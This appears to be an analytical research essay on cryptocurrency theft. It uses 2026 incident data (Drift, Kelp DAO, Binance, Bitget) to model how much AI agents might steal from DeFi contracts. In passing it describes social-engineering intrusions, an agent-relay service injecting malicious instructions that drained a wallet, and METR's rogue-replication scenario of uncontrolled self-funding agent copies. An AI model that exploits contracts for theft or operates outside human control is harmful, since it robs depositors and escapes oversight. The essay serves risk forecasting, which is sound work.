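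Small groups often control emergency actions even where token holders appear to. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) sorts these actions by who took them: a fixed set of key holders, a body with delegated powers, or token holders by vote. On closer inspection, it moved several cases out of the token-holder category, including a pause at Aave, where a guardian with limited powers had acted before any wider discussion.

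Those with the power to reverse a theft may also have the power to do much else. In March 2025, for example, Protos reported that Cronos's exchange partner, Crypto.com, had used its majority among the validators to push through the re-creation of 70 billion tokens that Cronos had "permanently" destroyed in 2021. Liquid has a different weakness, since critics quoted by Gizmodo say its signers would have installed any update Blockstream gave them. If so, requiring 11 approvals offered little more protection than requiring one.

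The danger depends on what the power allows. A thief with the key to a pause switch can lock depositors out but can't take their money, whereas one who can replace core contracts, as Arbitrum's council did for its rescue, can move anyone's money. Drift also had a Security Council, and in April the thieves took over its administrative powers, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

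## Does theft move from contract code to keys and suppliers?

The thieves who took over Drift's Security Council did not need a flaw in its contracts. If contracts become harder to rob, more thieves may target the people and systems that control the money. This displacement argument implies that depositors gain less from better code than a fall in code exploits suggests. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) treats the October theft from Binance as further evidence that the weakest point has shifted from code to people and keys.

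An example with invented numbers shows how better auditing could move theft elsewhere without reducing it. A group of thieves has time for one project. Searching contracts for flaws would cost $200,000 and give a 10% chance of stealing $10 million. Deceiving a company's staff would cost $500,000 and give a 2% chance of stealing $50 million. The expected theft is $1 million either way, so the group chooses the cheaper project, searching contracts. If better auditing halves its chance of finding a flaw, the group switches to deception. Its expected profit falls from $800,000 to $500,000, but the expected theft is still $1 million.

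### Have thieves switched?

Stolen keys can account for a growing share of losses even if no attackers switch from exploiting code to stealing keys. If code exploits and key thefts each cost $100 million one year, and code exploits fall to $50 million the next while key thefts stay the same, the share from keys rises from 50% to 67%. Stronger evidence of a switch would be key thefts becoming more common as code exploits became rarer, or groups known for exploiting contracts starting to deceive staff. The pattern should also hold when the few largest thefts are left out.

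Beyer's data cover the longest period. He groups together thefts through stolen keys, deception, compromised suppliers and the capture of a protocol's voting system:

| Year | All thefts | Through people, keys, suppliers or votes | Share of thefts | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | 11 | 24% | 17% |
| 2023 | 53 | 19 | 36% | 66% |
| 2024 | 45 | 17 | 38% | 75% |
| 2025 | 59 | 19 | 32% | 71% |
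| January to March 2026 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 25% |

Much of the apparent jump after 2022 in the last column comes from how Beyer classified one theft. In March 2022, thieves took $624 million from Ronin, the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity, after obtaining the keys of five of its nine validators. He describes this as a key theft, yet his $502 million total for that category in 2022 is too small to include it. Adding Ronin raises the 2022 share from 17% to 39%. Without the Bybit theft, the 2025 share falls from 71% to about 25%.

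The number of such thefts barely changed between 2023 and 2025. It rose after 2022, when they made up 11 of 46 thefts, but that rise could be due to chance. If a third of all thefts were of this kind every year, we would still expect 11 or fewer out of 46 in more than one year in ten.

Comparisons between single quarters can support almost any conclusion. These are the changes in losses from a year earlier, from Hacken (2026) for the first quarter and Hacken's next report for the second:

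| 2026 | Contract bugs | Keys and other access failures |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | up 213% | down 96% |
| April to June | down 67% | up 132% |

Two exceptionally large thefts in 2025 distort the quarterly comparisons, in which theft seems to move towards contracts in the winter and away from them in the spring. The first quarter of 2025 included the Bybit theft, and the second included the Cetus exploit. According to CoinGeek's *Digital asset hack losses fall, but attack frequency stays high* (2025), CertiK put the combined losses from those two thefts at about $1.78 billion, compared with $690 million for everything else in that half-year.

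The same problem undermines the claim in MEXC News' *Crypto Hack Losses Drop 37% in Q3 2025 as Code Exploits Fall* (2025) that thieves had shifted from contracts to wallets. The article cited CertiK's figures, which showed losses from code flaws falling from $272 million in the second quarter to $78 million in the third. But the second-quarter figure included at least $223 million stolen from Cetus. Without that theft, losses from code flaws would have risen from under $50 million to $78 million.

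The number of code exploits more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so thieves as a group have not stopped attacking contracts. Some may have switched to keys, but these figures don't show it.

### How much of the money goes to North Korea?

North Korea accounts for most of the large thefts through people and keys. TRM Labs attributes about $643 million, or 66%, of losses in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, nearly all of it from the thefts at Drift and Kelp DAO. A year earlier, North Korea's share was about $1.7 billion of $2.3 billion, or 74%.

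The Binance theft raised North Korea's share further. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI holds North Korea responsible. North Korea denies it. The National puts thefts earlier in 2026 at between $2.35 billion and $2.68 billion. Adding Binance's $6.3 billion to both North Korea's total and the overall total gives North Korea somewhat under 80% of the money stolen by the end of October.

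The true share may be higher. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) reports that the investigator ZachXBT traced money from Binance and from the September theft at the exchange Bitget to the same address. That suggests the same thieves robbed both, although two groups could have used the same launderer.

Hacken says that nearly all recent thefts attributed to North Korea relied on deception and operational weaknesses instead of contract flaws. The Ronin theft, which the US Treasury blamed on North Korea's Lazarus Group, is an earlier example, from a time when DeFi losses were near their peak and contracts were presumably easier to rob. The Bybit thieves got in through the laptop of a developer at an outside platform the exchange relied on, according to Fortune (2026). The group that Drift blames for its loss had already used similar deception to take about $50 million from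 the lending protocol Radiant Capital in October 2024, according to Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026).

The most successful key thieves were stealing keys before contracts had improved much. Key theft is also older than DeFi. Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack* lists a loss of about $530 million at the exchange Coincheck in January 2018. The share of losses that comes from key theft each year depends largely on whether North Korea carries out a huge theft, which has little to do with the quality of contract audits.

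### Was Zeller right about code?

Two companies' figures for 2026 allow a rough test of Zeller's claim that code caused under 10% of the past year's DeFi problems:

| | Code exploits: share of thefts | Code exploits: share of losses | Infrastructure: share of thefts | Infrastructure: share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, January to June | 60% (125 of 207) | at most 22% | about 15% | about 76% |
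| Hacken, April to June | 66% (44 of 67) | 11% | 31% (21 of 67) | 88% |

Zeller's claim is badly wrong if measured by number of thefts. There were 125 code exploits in six months, so the claim could hold only if DeFi had more than 1,250 problems of all kinds. Zeller also included badly set parameters and collapsing collateral, which can cost depositors money without a theft, but nobody seems to count those. CryptoPotato quotes a developer at Polaris Finance who went further and called contract exploits "almost non-existent these days" in a quarter that had 44 of them.

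Measured by value, the claim is much closer to being true. Hacken's 11% for the second quarter is just over Zeller's limit, and its *2025 TRUST Report* (2025) gives about 10% for the first nine months of 2025. These shares are so small because a few huge thefts dominate the totals. Without Drift and Kelp DAO, infrastructure's share of the half-year's losses in TRM Labs' data would fall from 76% to about 41%, and code exploits could account for about half. The remaining infrastructure compromises would still average over $5 million each, compared with less than $2 million for code exploits.

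These percentages also make Zeller's claim look stronger than it is, because they include thefts from exchanges and private individuals, while he was talking about DeFi. Hacken's quarterly figures put DeFi losses between July 2025 and June 2026 at $1.15 billion. Contract bugs cost about $221 million in the second half of 2025 (the year's $512 million minus losses in the first two quarters) and $174 million in the first half of 2026. Together, these bugs account for about a third of DeFi losses, or more than two thirds if the losses from Drift and Kelp DAO are excluded. Both shares assume that all the contract exploits hit DeFi protocols, which is nearly true.

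Zeller was right that the two largest DeFi thefts of the spring did not start with a contract bug. In other protocols, faulty code still cost depositors more than any other threat.

### How did the largest thieves get in?

Only two of these five large thefts from 2026 hit DeFi protocols:

| Victim | Loss | DeFi? | How the thieves got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | $285 million | Yes | Deceived people with signing power |
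| Kelp DAO | $292 million | Yes | Fed false data to a bridge's only verifier |
| Coldcard users | about $116 million | No, private wallets | Used a flaw in the device's built-in software |
| Bitget | $387 million | No, company-run exchange | Used a flaw in an outside security product |
| Binance | $6.3 billion | No, company-run exchange | Deceived engineers and infected their computers |

Drift and Kelp DAO account for less than 8% of the combined loss. Binance and Bitget control the wallets that hold their customers' money, so thefts from them are not evidence of how safe smart contracts are.

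Starting in the fall of 2025, the Drift thieves posed as a trading firm. Mondaq reports that they met staff in person, attended industry conferences, helped fix small problems and deposited over $1 million of their own money. They got two of the Security Council's five members to sign transactions in advance, and the signers didn't realize that these would hand over control of the protocol. Two signatures were enough, and no timelock delayed the handover. Hacken says the thieves then emptied the vaults in about twelve minutes.

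Kelp DAO's bridge released tokens whenever a single verifier, run by the company LayerZero, confirmed that someone had deposited matching tokens on another blockchain. The thieves got the verifier to confirm deposits that did not exist. They received about 116,500 unbacked tokens and borrowed against them on Aave, which left some $177 million of bad debt, according to Hacken. A second, independent verifier might have stopped the theft. An AI agent reading Kelp DAO's settings could perhaps have noticed that there was only one verifier, but to steal the tokens it would still have had to get the verifier to confirm a false deposit.

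The Coldcard and Bitget thefts began with flaws in ordinary software. A 2021 error in Coldcard's key generation cost its users about $116 million, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*. At Bitget, a flaw in another company's security product let thieves order transfers from the exchange's wallets, according to iProUP. Bitget put the loss at more than $350 million, while Hacken put it at $387 million.

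The Binance theft took five months. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarizes Binance's preliminary report. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallet systems installed a tampered program while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.

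In September they offered another engineer a fake job. After two interviews and a video screening, the supposed employer asked the engineer to take a programming test, and the engineer opened the test files on a company computer. The files contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognize. In October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. From there they reached the service that signs withdrawals. Binance found no sign that they obtained a wallet's private key.

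Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, adds that Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year. Even after partners froze close to $3 billion of the $6.3 billion, the thieves averaged over $55 million for each of the 58 attempts. Thieves who can expect anything like that return can afford to deposit $1 million at Drift to appear legitimate.

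### Are suppliers and tools a different kind of target?

iProUP reports that Hacken attributed $906 million, or 77% of losses in the third quarter of 2026 before the Binance theft, to suppliers, development tools and late security fixes. A normal contract audit does not cover most of these causes. Hacken recommends that audits also cover custody systems, bridges, price sources, suppliers and the tools that authorize transfers.

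The 77% figure is weaker evidence of displacement than it appears because it again depends on a few cases. Bitget, the Liquid Network and Coldcard account for about $822 million of the $906 million. Losses from contract bugs also rose that quarter, from $88 million to $228 million, so supplier losses did not replace them.

All three of those thefts exploited software flaws. None is known to have required months of deception, although Bitget's thieves may have needed some access to its systems first. These thefts and the contract exploits make up almost 90% of the quarter's losses. In the second quarter, by contrast, 75% of losses came from Drift and Kelp DAO, where the thieves had to deceive people or a verifier.

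Whether a theft is classed as contract or infrastructure is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI agent could carry it out. An agent that is good at finding flaws might manage something like the Coldcard theft, which counts as infrastructure, but have no chance of repeating the theft from Drift, a DeFi protocol.

### Could an AI agent steal this way?

The strongest reason to leave the largest thefts out of a forecast is that they required abilities that reading public code does not. An AI agent cannot meet people in person at a conference. The Binance attackers had to stay unnoticed on company computers for weeks, and METR found that stealth was one of agents' weaknesses. The thieves also had the backing of a state, which gave them time, money, laundering networks and little fear of arrest.

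A forecaster's starting figure depends heavily on which thefts are counted. Contract bugs cost about $402 million in the first nine months of 2026. All cryptocurrency theft up to the end of October came to more than 20 times as much, most of it from Binance.

But AI also makes deception easier. Fortune (2025) reports that North Koreans working undercover as IT staff at cryptocurrency companies used AI to pretend they lived in other countries. Stephen Ajayi, a researcher at Hacken, says criminals already use language models to phish and impersonate people on a large scale, find known flaws in live code and write exploits faster. He adds that none of this has yet produced a new kind of attack.

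Carsten Menke of the bank Julius Baer told Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026) that there was no evidence AI carried out the Binance theft, though he thinks AI makes such attacks faster and cheaper. He mentioned industry estimates that AI plays some part in a quarter of malicious breaches. That could mean anything from a better-written email to an AI agent working alone.

Unlike those at Drift, the reported steps at Binance did not require anyone to meet in person. The attackers used a job platform, online interviews, a video screening and a programming test. A language model could write the messages and the test, and generated video might get it through the screening. Fifty-seven failures would also cost an AI agent's owner much less than they cost a team of people, although sending thousands of clumsy job offers would soon alert companies.

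AI tools have also given attackers new ways to break in. The first Binance engineer was trying to install one, and the attackers later misused another inside the company. Hacken's report describes an April 2026 study of services that pass messages between AI agents and the models behind them. Some of these services inserted malicious instructions, and at least one emptied a wallet.

Displacement could also be stronger among AI agents than among people. Someone who has spent years learning to exploit lending contracts may be bad at running a fake job interview, which limits how easily human thieves can switch. A model that reads contracts can also read a wallet's built-in software, search a supplier's product for flaws and message an engineer while posing as a recruiter. If contracts became too hard to exploit, its owner could switch it to one of those targets the same day.

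## How far should theft records be discounted?

Choosing a starting figure for a forecast is harder when an AI agent can move from lending contracts to wallet software. Frances reports that thieves took $8.74 billion in the first ten months of 2026, or $2.38 billion excluding Binance, according to the data site DefiLlama. Neither figure measures what AI agents could earn, so a forecaster has to multiply by several shares and then add the money that people never looked for.

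### From recorded losses to a forecast

The calculation is

*yearly takings = recorded losses × reachable share × share left × share won × share kept + new money*

The reachable share is the fraction of past losses caused by theft methods an agent could use. In Hacken's figures for January to September 2026, contract bugs caused about 17% of all losses. Adding the software flaws at the Liquid Network, Coldcard and Bitget raises the share to about 50%.

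The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports Immunefi's finding that losses from DeFi exploits had fallen 74% from their 2022 peak, but this compares $2.62 billion for a full year with $680.3 million for half a year. At the same pace, the full year would come to $1.36 billion, a fall of 48%. The $680.3 million is also poor evidence about contract code. Most companies estimate that code exploits in that half-year came to about $200 million or less, so the total must include the thefts from Drift or Kelp DAO, and probably both. As a share of deposits, losses from contract bugs hardly changed between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

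The share won is the part of the remaining theft that AI agents take on their own. People take the rest, and many of them will also use AI.

The share kept is what remains of the stolen value after recoveries, laundering costs and the fall in a token's price as the thief sells it. In 2025, defenders froze 9.52% of stolen funds and returned 6.52%, according to Global Ledger figures published by MEXC. Nearly half of the stolen money was still unspent when Global Ledger checked, so some thieves may still lose more of it. Agents that exploit code may keep less than the average thief. Blockaid found that teams could sometimes freeze funds or negotiate returns after code exploits, while money taken with stolen keys usually disappeared through mixers or other blockchains, CryptoPotato reports.

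New money is money that people never took because searching for it required too much effort. LCX (2026) reports that Natalie Newson of CertiK expects AI to matter most "where human effort has traditionally been the bottleneck".

Small thefts give a rough idea of how much new money there might be. In the first half of 2026, Immunefi counted 207 hacks worth $972 million, while the auditing company Quill Audits counted 87 DeFi hacks worth $935.3 million, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). The two companies did not count quite the same things, but if the difference consisted of 120 small thefts, those thefts averaged about $300,000 each and at that rate would add up to $73 million a year.

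### Three illustrative cases

All three cases below start from $3 billion, roughly a year of recorded losses at the 2026 rate, excluding Binance. The other numbers are round illustrations, some based on data and the rest on guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded losses | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Reachable share | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Share left | 50% | 75% | 100% |
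| Share won | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Share kept | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Takings from known kinds of theft | $7.5 million | $144 million | $1.08 billion |
| New money, after rivals and recoveries | $5 million | $50 million | $300 million |
| **Yearly takings of all AI agents** | **about $13 million** | **about $190 million** | **about $1.4 billion** |

The high figure for new money assumes that code exploits increase by another 43 a quarter, as they did between the first and third quarters of 2026, when they rose from 28 to 71. At $1.5 million each, the additional exploits would bring in about $260 million a year.

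In the middle case, agents take about 6% of all recorded losses, so a forecast that used the whole theft record would be about 15 times too high. A forecast that used only losses from contract bugs, $600 million a year, would be only about three times too high.

Changing one factor at a time in the middle case shows where better information would help most:

| Factor changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value | Data behind it |
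|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable share | $122 million | $410 million | Good on past thefts, weaker on what agents can do |
| Share left | $146 million | $242 million | Weak, because deposits and attackers changed too |
| Share won | $86 million | $338 million | Almost none |
| Share kept | $140 million | $212 million | Fair, but a few cases dominate |
| New money | $149 million | $444 million | Almost none |

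New money and the reachable share change the result most, by nearly $300 million each, followed by the share won. Recovery changes it least, although some of the better data is on recovery. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much stolen money is recovered could be wrong by a factor of three.

The factors also affect one another. Audits that remove the easiest flaws leave the hard ones, which agents may be less likely to exploit. If people with AI tools are already robbing small contracts, the $3 billion already includes part of the new money, and the formula counts that part twice.

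### Why a thousand agents don't earn a thousand times as much

Two agents can write the same report or sell the same service to different customers, but they can't both empty the same contract. Suppose that 100 contracts each have a flaw exposing $1 million, and that each agent independently has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw during the year. Together, *A* agents can expect to take

*$100 million × (1 − 0.95ᴬ)*

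| Agents | Total takings | Takings per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 10 | $40 million | $4 million |
| 100 | $99 million | $990,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |

A thousand agents take 20 times as much as one. If they are copies of the same model, they may take even less, because they will tend to miss the same flaws.

Rivals have a reason to keep joining as long as an extra agent can expect to steal more than it costs to run. If an agent costs $50,000 a year, 2,000 of them would spend the whole $100 million on searching. Depositors would lose $100 million, and the thieves as a group would make no profit. In METR's rogue replication scenario, agents must pay for their own computing power, so a large total stolen does not mean that each agent can afford to keep running.

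An attacker who gets a capable model before everyone else can steal much more than those who get it later. In the example, an attacker who runs 100 agents before any rival starts can take $99 million. Rivals who get the model a year later find almost nothing left in the old contracts and must compete for newly created flaws. If those flaws expose $20 million a year, the first attacker takes nearly five times the annual amount available to all later attackers combined. Such a large early theft would be a poor predictor of losses in later years, for the same reason that a backlog produces a temporary jump in the stock-and-flow model.

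Attackers can occasionally profit from a flaw twice. The Verus bridge lost money on July 23, 2026, about two months after an earlier theft. CryptoPotato reports that Blockaid traced both thefts to the same bridge contract and class of bug.

### Races between attackers

The first person to find a flaw may not get the money, because a rival can copy the pending attack and pay to have the copy processed first. White hats sometimes try this too. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), the first large study of front-running on Ethereum, found that building bots to do this required no advanced programming and that example code was easy to find.

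In *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) measured how much a better copying program, APE, could earn. APE runs a pending transaction on a private copy of the blockchain, finds any check that would stop a stranger from using it, and builds new contracts without that check. It can do this without identifying why the transaction is profitable. In a simulation covering August 2021 to July 2022, APE could have made $149 million on Ethereum and $43 million on BNB Smart Chain.

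About $74 million of that came from copying 35 known attacks. Each copy took 0.07 seconds on average, while Ethereum added a new block of transactions about every 13 seconds. These earnings are an upper estimate because Qin and colleagues assumed the copier could always go first. APE also could not invent attacks, so someone else had to find each one first.

By 2023, most thieves were hiding their transactions until they entered the ledger. Of the 158 attack transactions that *BACKRUNNER* examined, only 17 were publicly visible beforehand. Bots intercepted less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the total loss. An AI agent could send its transactions privately as easily as a person could.

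A thief who doesn't hide the transaction may get nothing, and the bots that copy it may not get much either. In the staged $3,000 theft that *BACKRUNNER* describes, at least six bots made 189 bids in under 0.6 seconds, and the winner paid about 80% of the money to the blockchain's operators. A forecaster who treated recorded losses as thieves' income would therefore overstate that income, even before any laundering.

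Thieves can't hide a successful attack, and the first thief often leaves money behind. The first attacker of the token project INS20 took about $2,000, and later ones took more than $692,000. At the exchange Curve, the first theft cost $11 million, and later thefts from similar contracts cost over $60 million. An agent that searched for every copy of a flaw before using it might have taken much more. Claude Opus 4.5 did something like this in Anthropic's tests when it looked for FPC's weakness elsewhere.

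Copying bots took less than a tenth of the money in the *BACKRUNNER* sample, so they are a small threat to a careful agent's share. Competition to find the flaw first is probably more important, but hardly anyone has measured it. Of the two flaws found in Anthropic's live scan, an attacker exploited one within four days, and a white hat rescued the money exposed by the other.

### What the record leaves out, and what it exaggerates

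Very large thefts are rare, so the record understates expected losses in most years and overstates them in the years when such thefts happen. If a $1 billion code exploit happens once a decade on average, it adds $100 million a year to expected losses, but it is absent from the record in nine years out of ten. In the year it happens, the record exceeds the long-run average by $900 million. Similarly, a $6.3 billion Binance theft every ten years would justify adding $630 million to the yearly figure, provided that AI agents could carry out such a theft.

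Small thefts are more likely to be missing from the records. The news site Protos's list, for example, generally leaves out losses under $100,000. A thousand unrecorded thefts of $30,000 would add $30 million, or 1%, to the $3 billion in the example, but they would add 60% to the middle case's new money because cheap search makes the most difference for small targets.

Better detection can also make theft appear to grow. *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026), a Protos article, points out that AI tools help researchers pick out suspicious transactions. A rise in recorded thefts may therefore partly reflect thefts that would have gone unnoticed in 2023.

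Contracts with no recorded theft may be less safe than they look. Suppose that one contract in five has a serious flaw, and that a skilled search would find it 70% of the time. If a thief searched a contract and found nothing, the chance that it is flawed falls from 20% to 7%. If nobody searched, the chance is still 20%. The theft record is blank in both cases, but a forecaster who treats the unsearched contract like the searched one will underestimate what cheap search can find.

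Theft records also omit money that white hats rescue. *BACKRUNNER*'s software helped rescue $11.2 million in 28 incidents over two months, a rate of $67 million a year for one rescue system. This money was exploitable value, but it belongs in a forecast of how much attackers will take only if they become faster than the rescuers.

Other errors make losses look too large. Blockaid listed the theft from Resolv Labs at $80 million, roughly the face value of the stablecoins the thief created, while Hacken put the loss at $25 million. The operator of the trading bot claimed a loss of $15 million, but Hacken notes that independent checks supported only $7.5 million. Yearly totals are uncertain too. For 2025, CertiK gives $3.35 billion and DefiLlama gives $2.72 billion, a difference larger than all of that year's losses from contract bugs.

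### If depositors leave

Thefts can also reduce what later thieves can take, because frightened users withdraw their deposits. CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?* reports that total value locked fell from about $172 billion in mid-April 2026 to $148 billion in late May, during five straight weeks of outflows. That $24 billion drop was 38 times what thieves took in April. Falling cryptocurrency prices caused some of the drop, because they lower the dollar value of deposits even if nobody withdraws.

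Withdrawals on this scale would slow the growth of theft without stopping it. Suppose protocols hold $100 billion and lose 0.5% a year, or $500 million. If better search doubles that rate, losses rise to $1 billion. If 14% of deposits then leave, as in April and May, losses are still $860 million. Losses would return to $500 million only if half of all deposits left.

The people who leave are also likely to be those who follow the news. Money in an abandoned contract often belongs to someone who has forgotten about it, so users' fear should affect theft from legacy contracts least. If cautious users move from many small protocols to a few large ones, total deposits may hardly change while the reward for breaking into a large protocol grows.

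Depositors in a lending protocol can't always withdraw their money when they want to, because they can take out only what borrowers have left. *Liquidity Risks in Lending Protocols* (Sun, Stasinakis and Sermpinis, 2022) studied Aave from December 2019 to January 2023 and found times when borrowers had taken nearly everything available. Repeat users supplied a large share of deposits, so a few big withdrawals could leave other depositors waiting for borrowers to repay. Meanwhile, the protocol still holds the borrowers' collateral, which a thief may be able to steal.

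Whether victims get their money back probably matters as well. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that the two big thefts in April led investors to flee one major platform and caused another to fail. Binance lost ten times as much in October but covered the loss itself. The Block's *Binance* (2026) reports that customers withdrew a net $3.65 billion, only 2.1% of its assets, in the first nine and a half hours after withdrawals reopened. Compensation protects depositors, but it also reassures them, so they leave more money where thieves can steal it.

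### How have earlier forecasts done?

Few published forecasts put a dollar figure on what AI agents will steal, but several make assumptions that later events can test. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is an alternative to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. It branches off in mid-2026, when developers openly release a capable model and copies of it begin to spread without human control. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 copies, and 70% focus on making money, legally and illegally.

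The theft record gives little sign of such a population. Hacken found no second-quarter code exploit that investigators had tied to AI, and METR judged in the spring that agents could start small rogue deployments but not make them robust. Contract bugs cost about $402 million in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of $536 million. Split among 70,000 agents, that would have been about $21 a day each, which might not pay for the computing power a capable model needs, so most of them would probably have needed other income.

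Xiao and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the amount agents could extract in tests had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. They expected the trend to level off eventually, and they did not forecast real thefts. Ten more months of growth at that rate would have raised the amount from $4.6 million to about $950 million by the end of September 2026.

Recorded losses from contract bugs grew much more slowly. They averaged about $110 million a quarter in the second half of 2025 and reached $228 million in the third quarter of 2026. Without Balancer and Tectonic, they rose from about $46 million to $108 million. Either way, losses slightly more than doubled, while the test trend implied nearly eight doublings. Thieves may have been slow to adopt the best models, but the comparison is a strong reason not to estimate losses directly from progress on a test.

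Long averages of past losses have also been poor predictors. Protos quotes an estimate by Pigi Finance, based on five years of hacks, that protocol exploits take 3.37% of DeFi assets a year, not counting bridge hacks or phishing. At that rate, the $70 billion on deposit in June 2026 would lose $2.4 billion a year, more than four times the actual rate of losses from contract bugs. The estimate is probably too high because it includes the much worse years around 2022.

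Using only the latest data would have caused the opposite mistake. Contract bugs cost about $87 million a quarter in the first half of 2026. A forecaster who expected the same for July to September would have predicted less than 40% of what thieves took.
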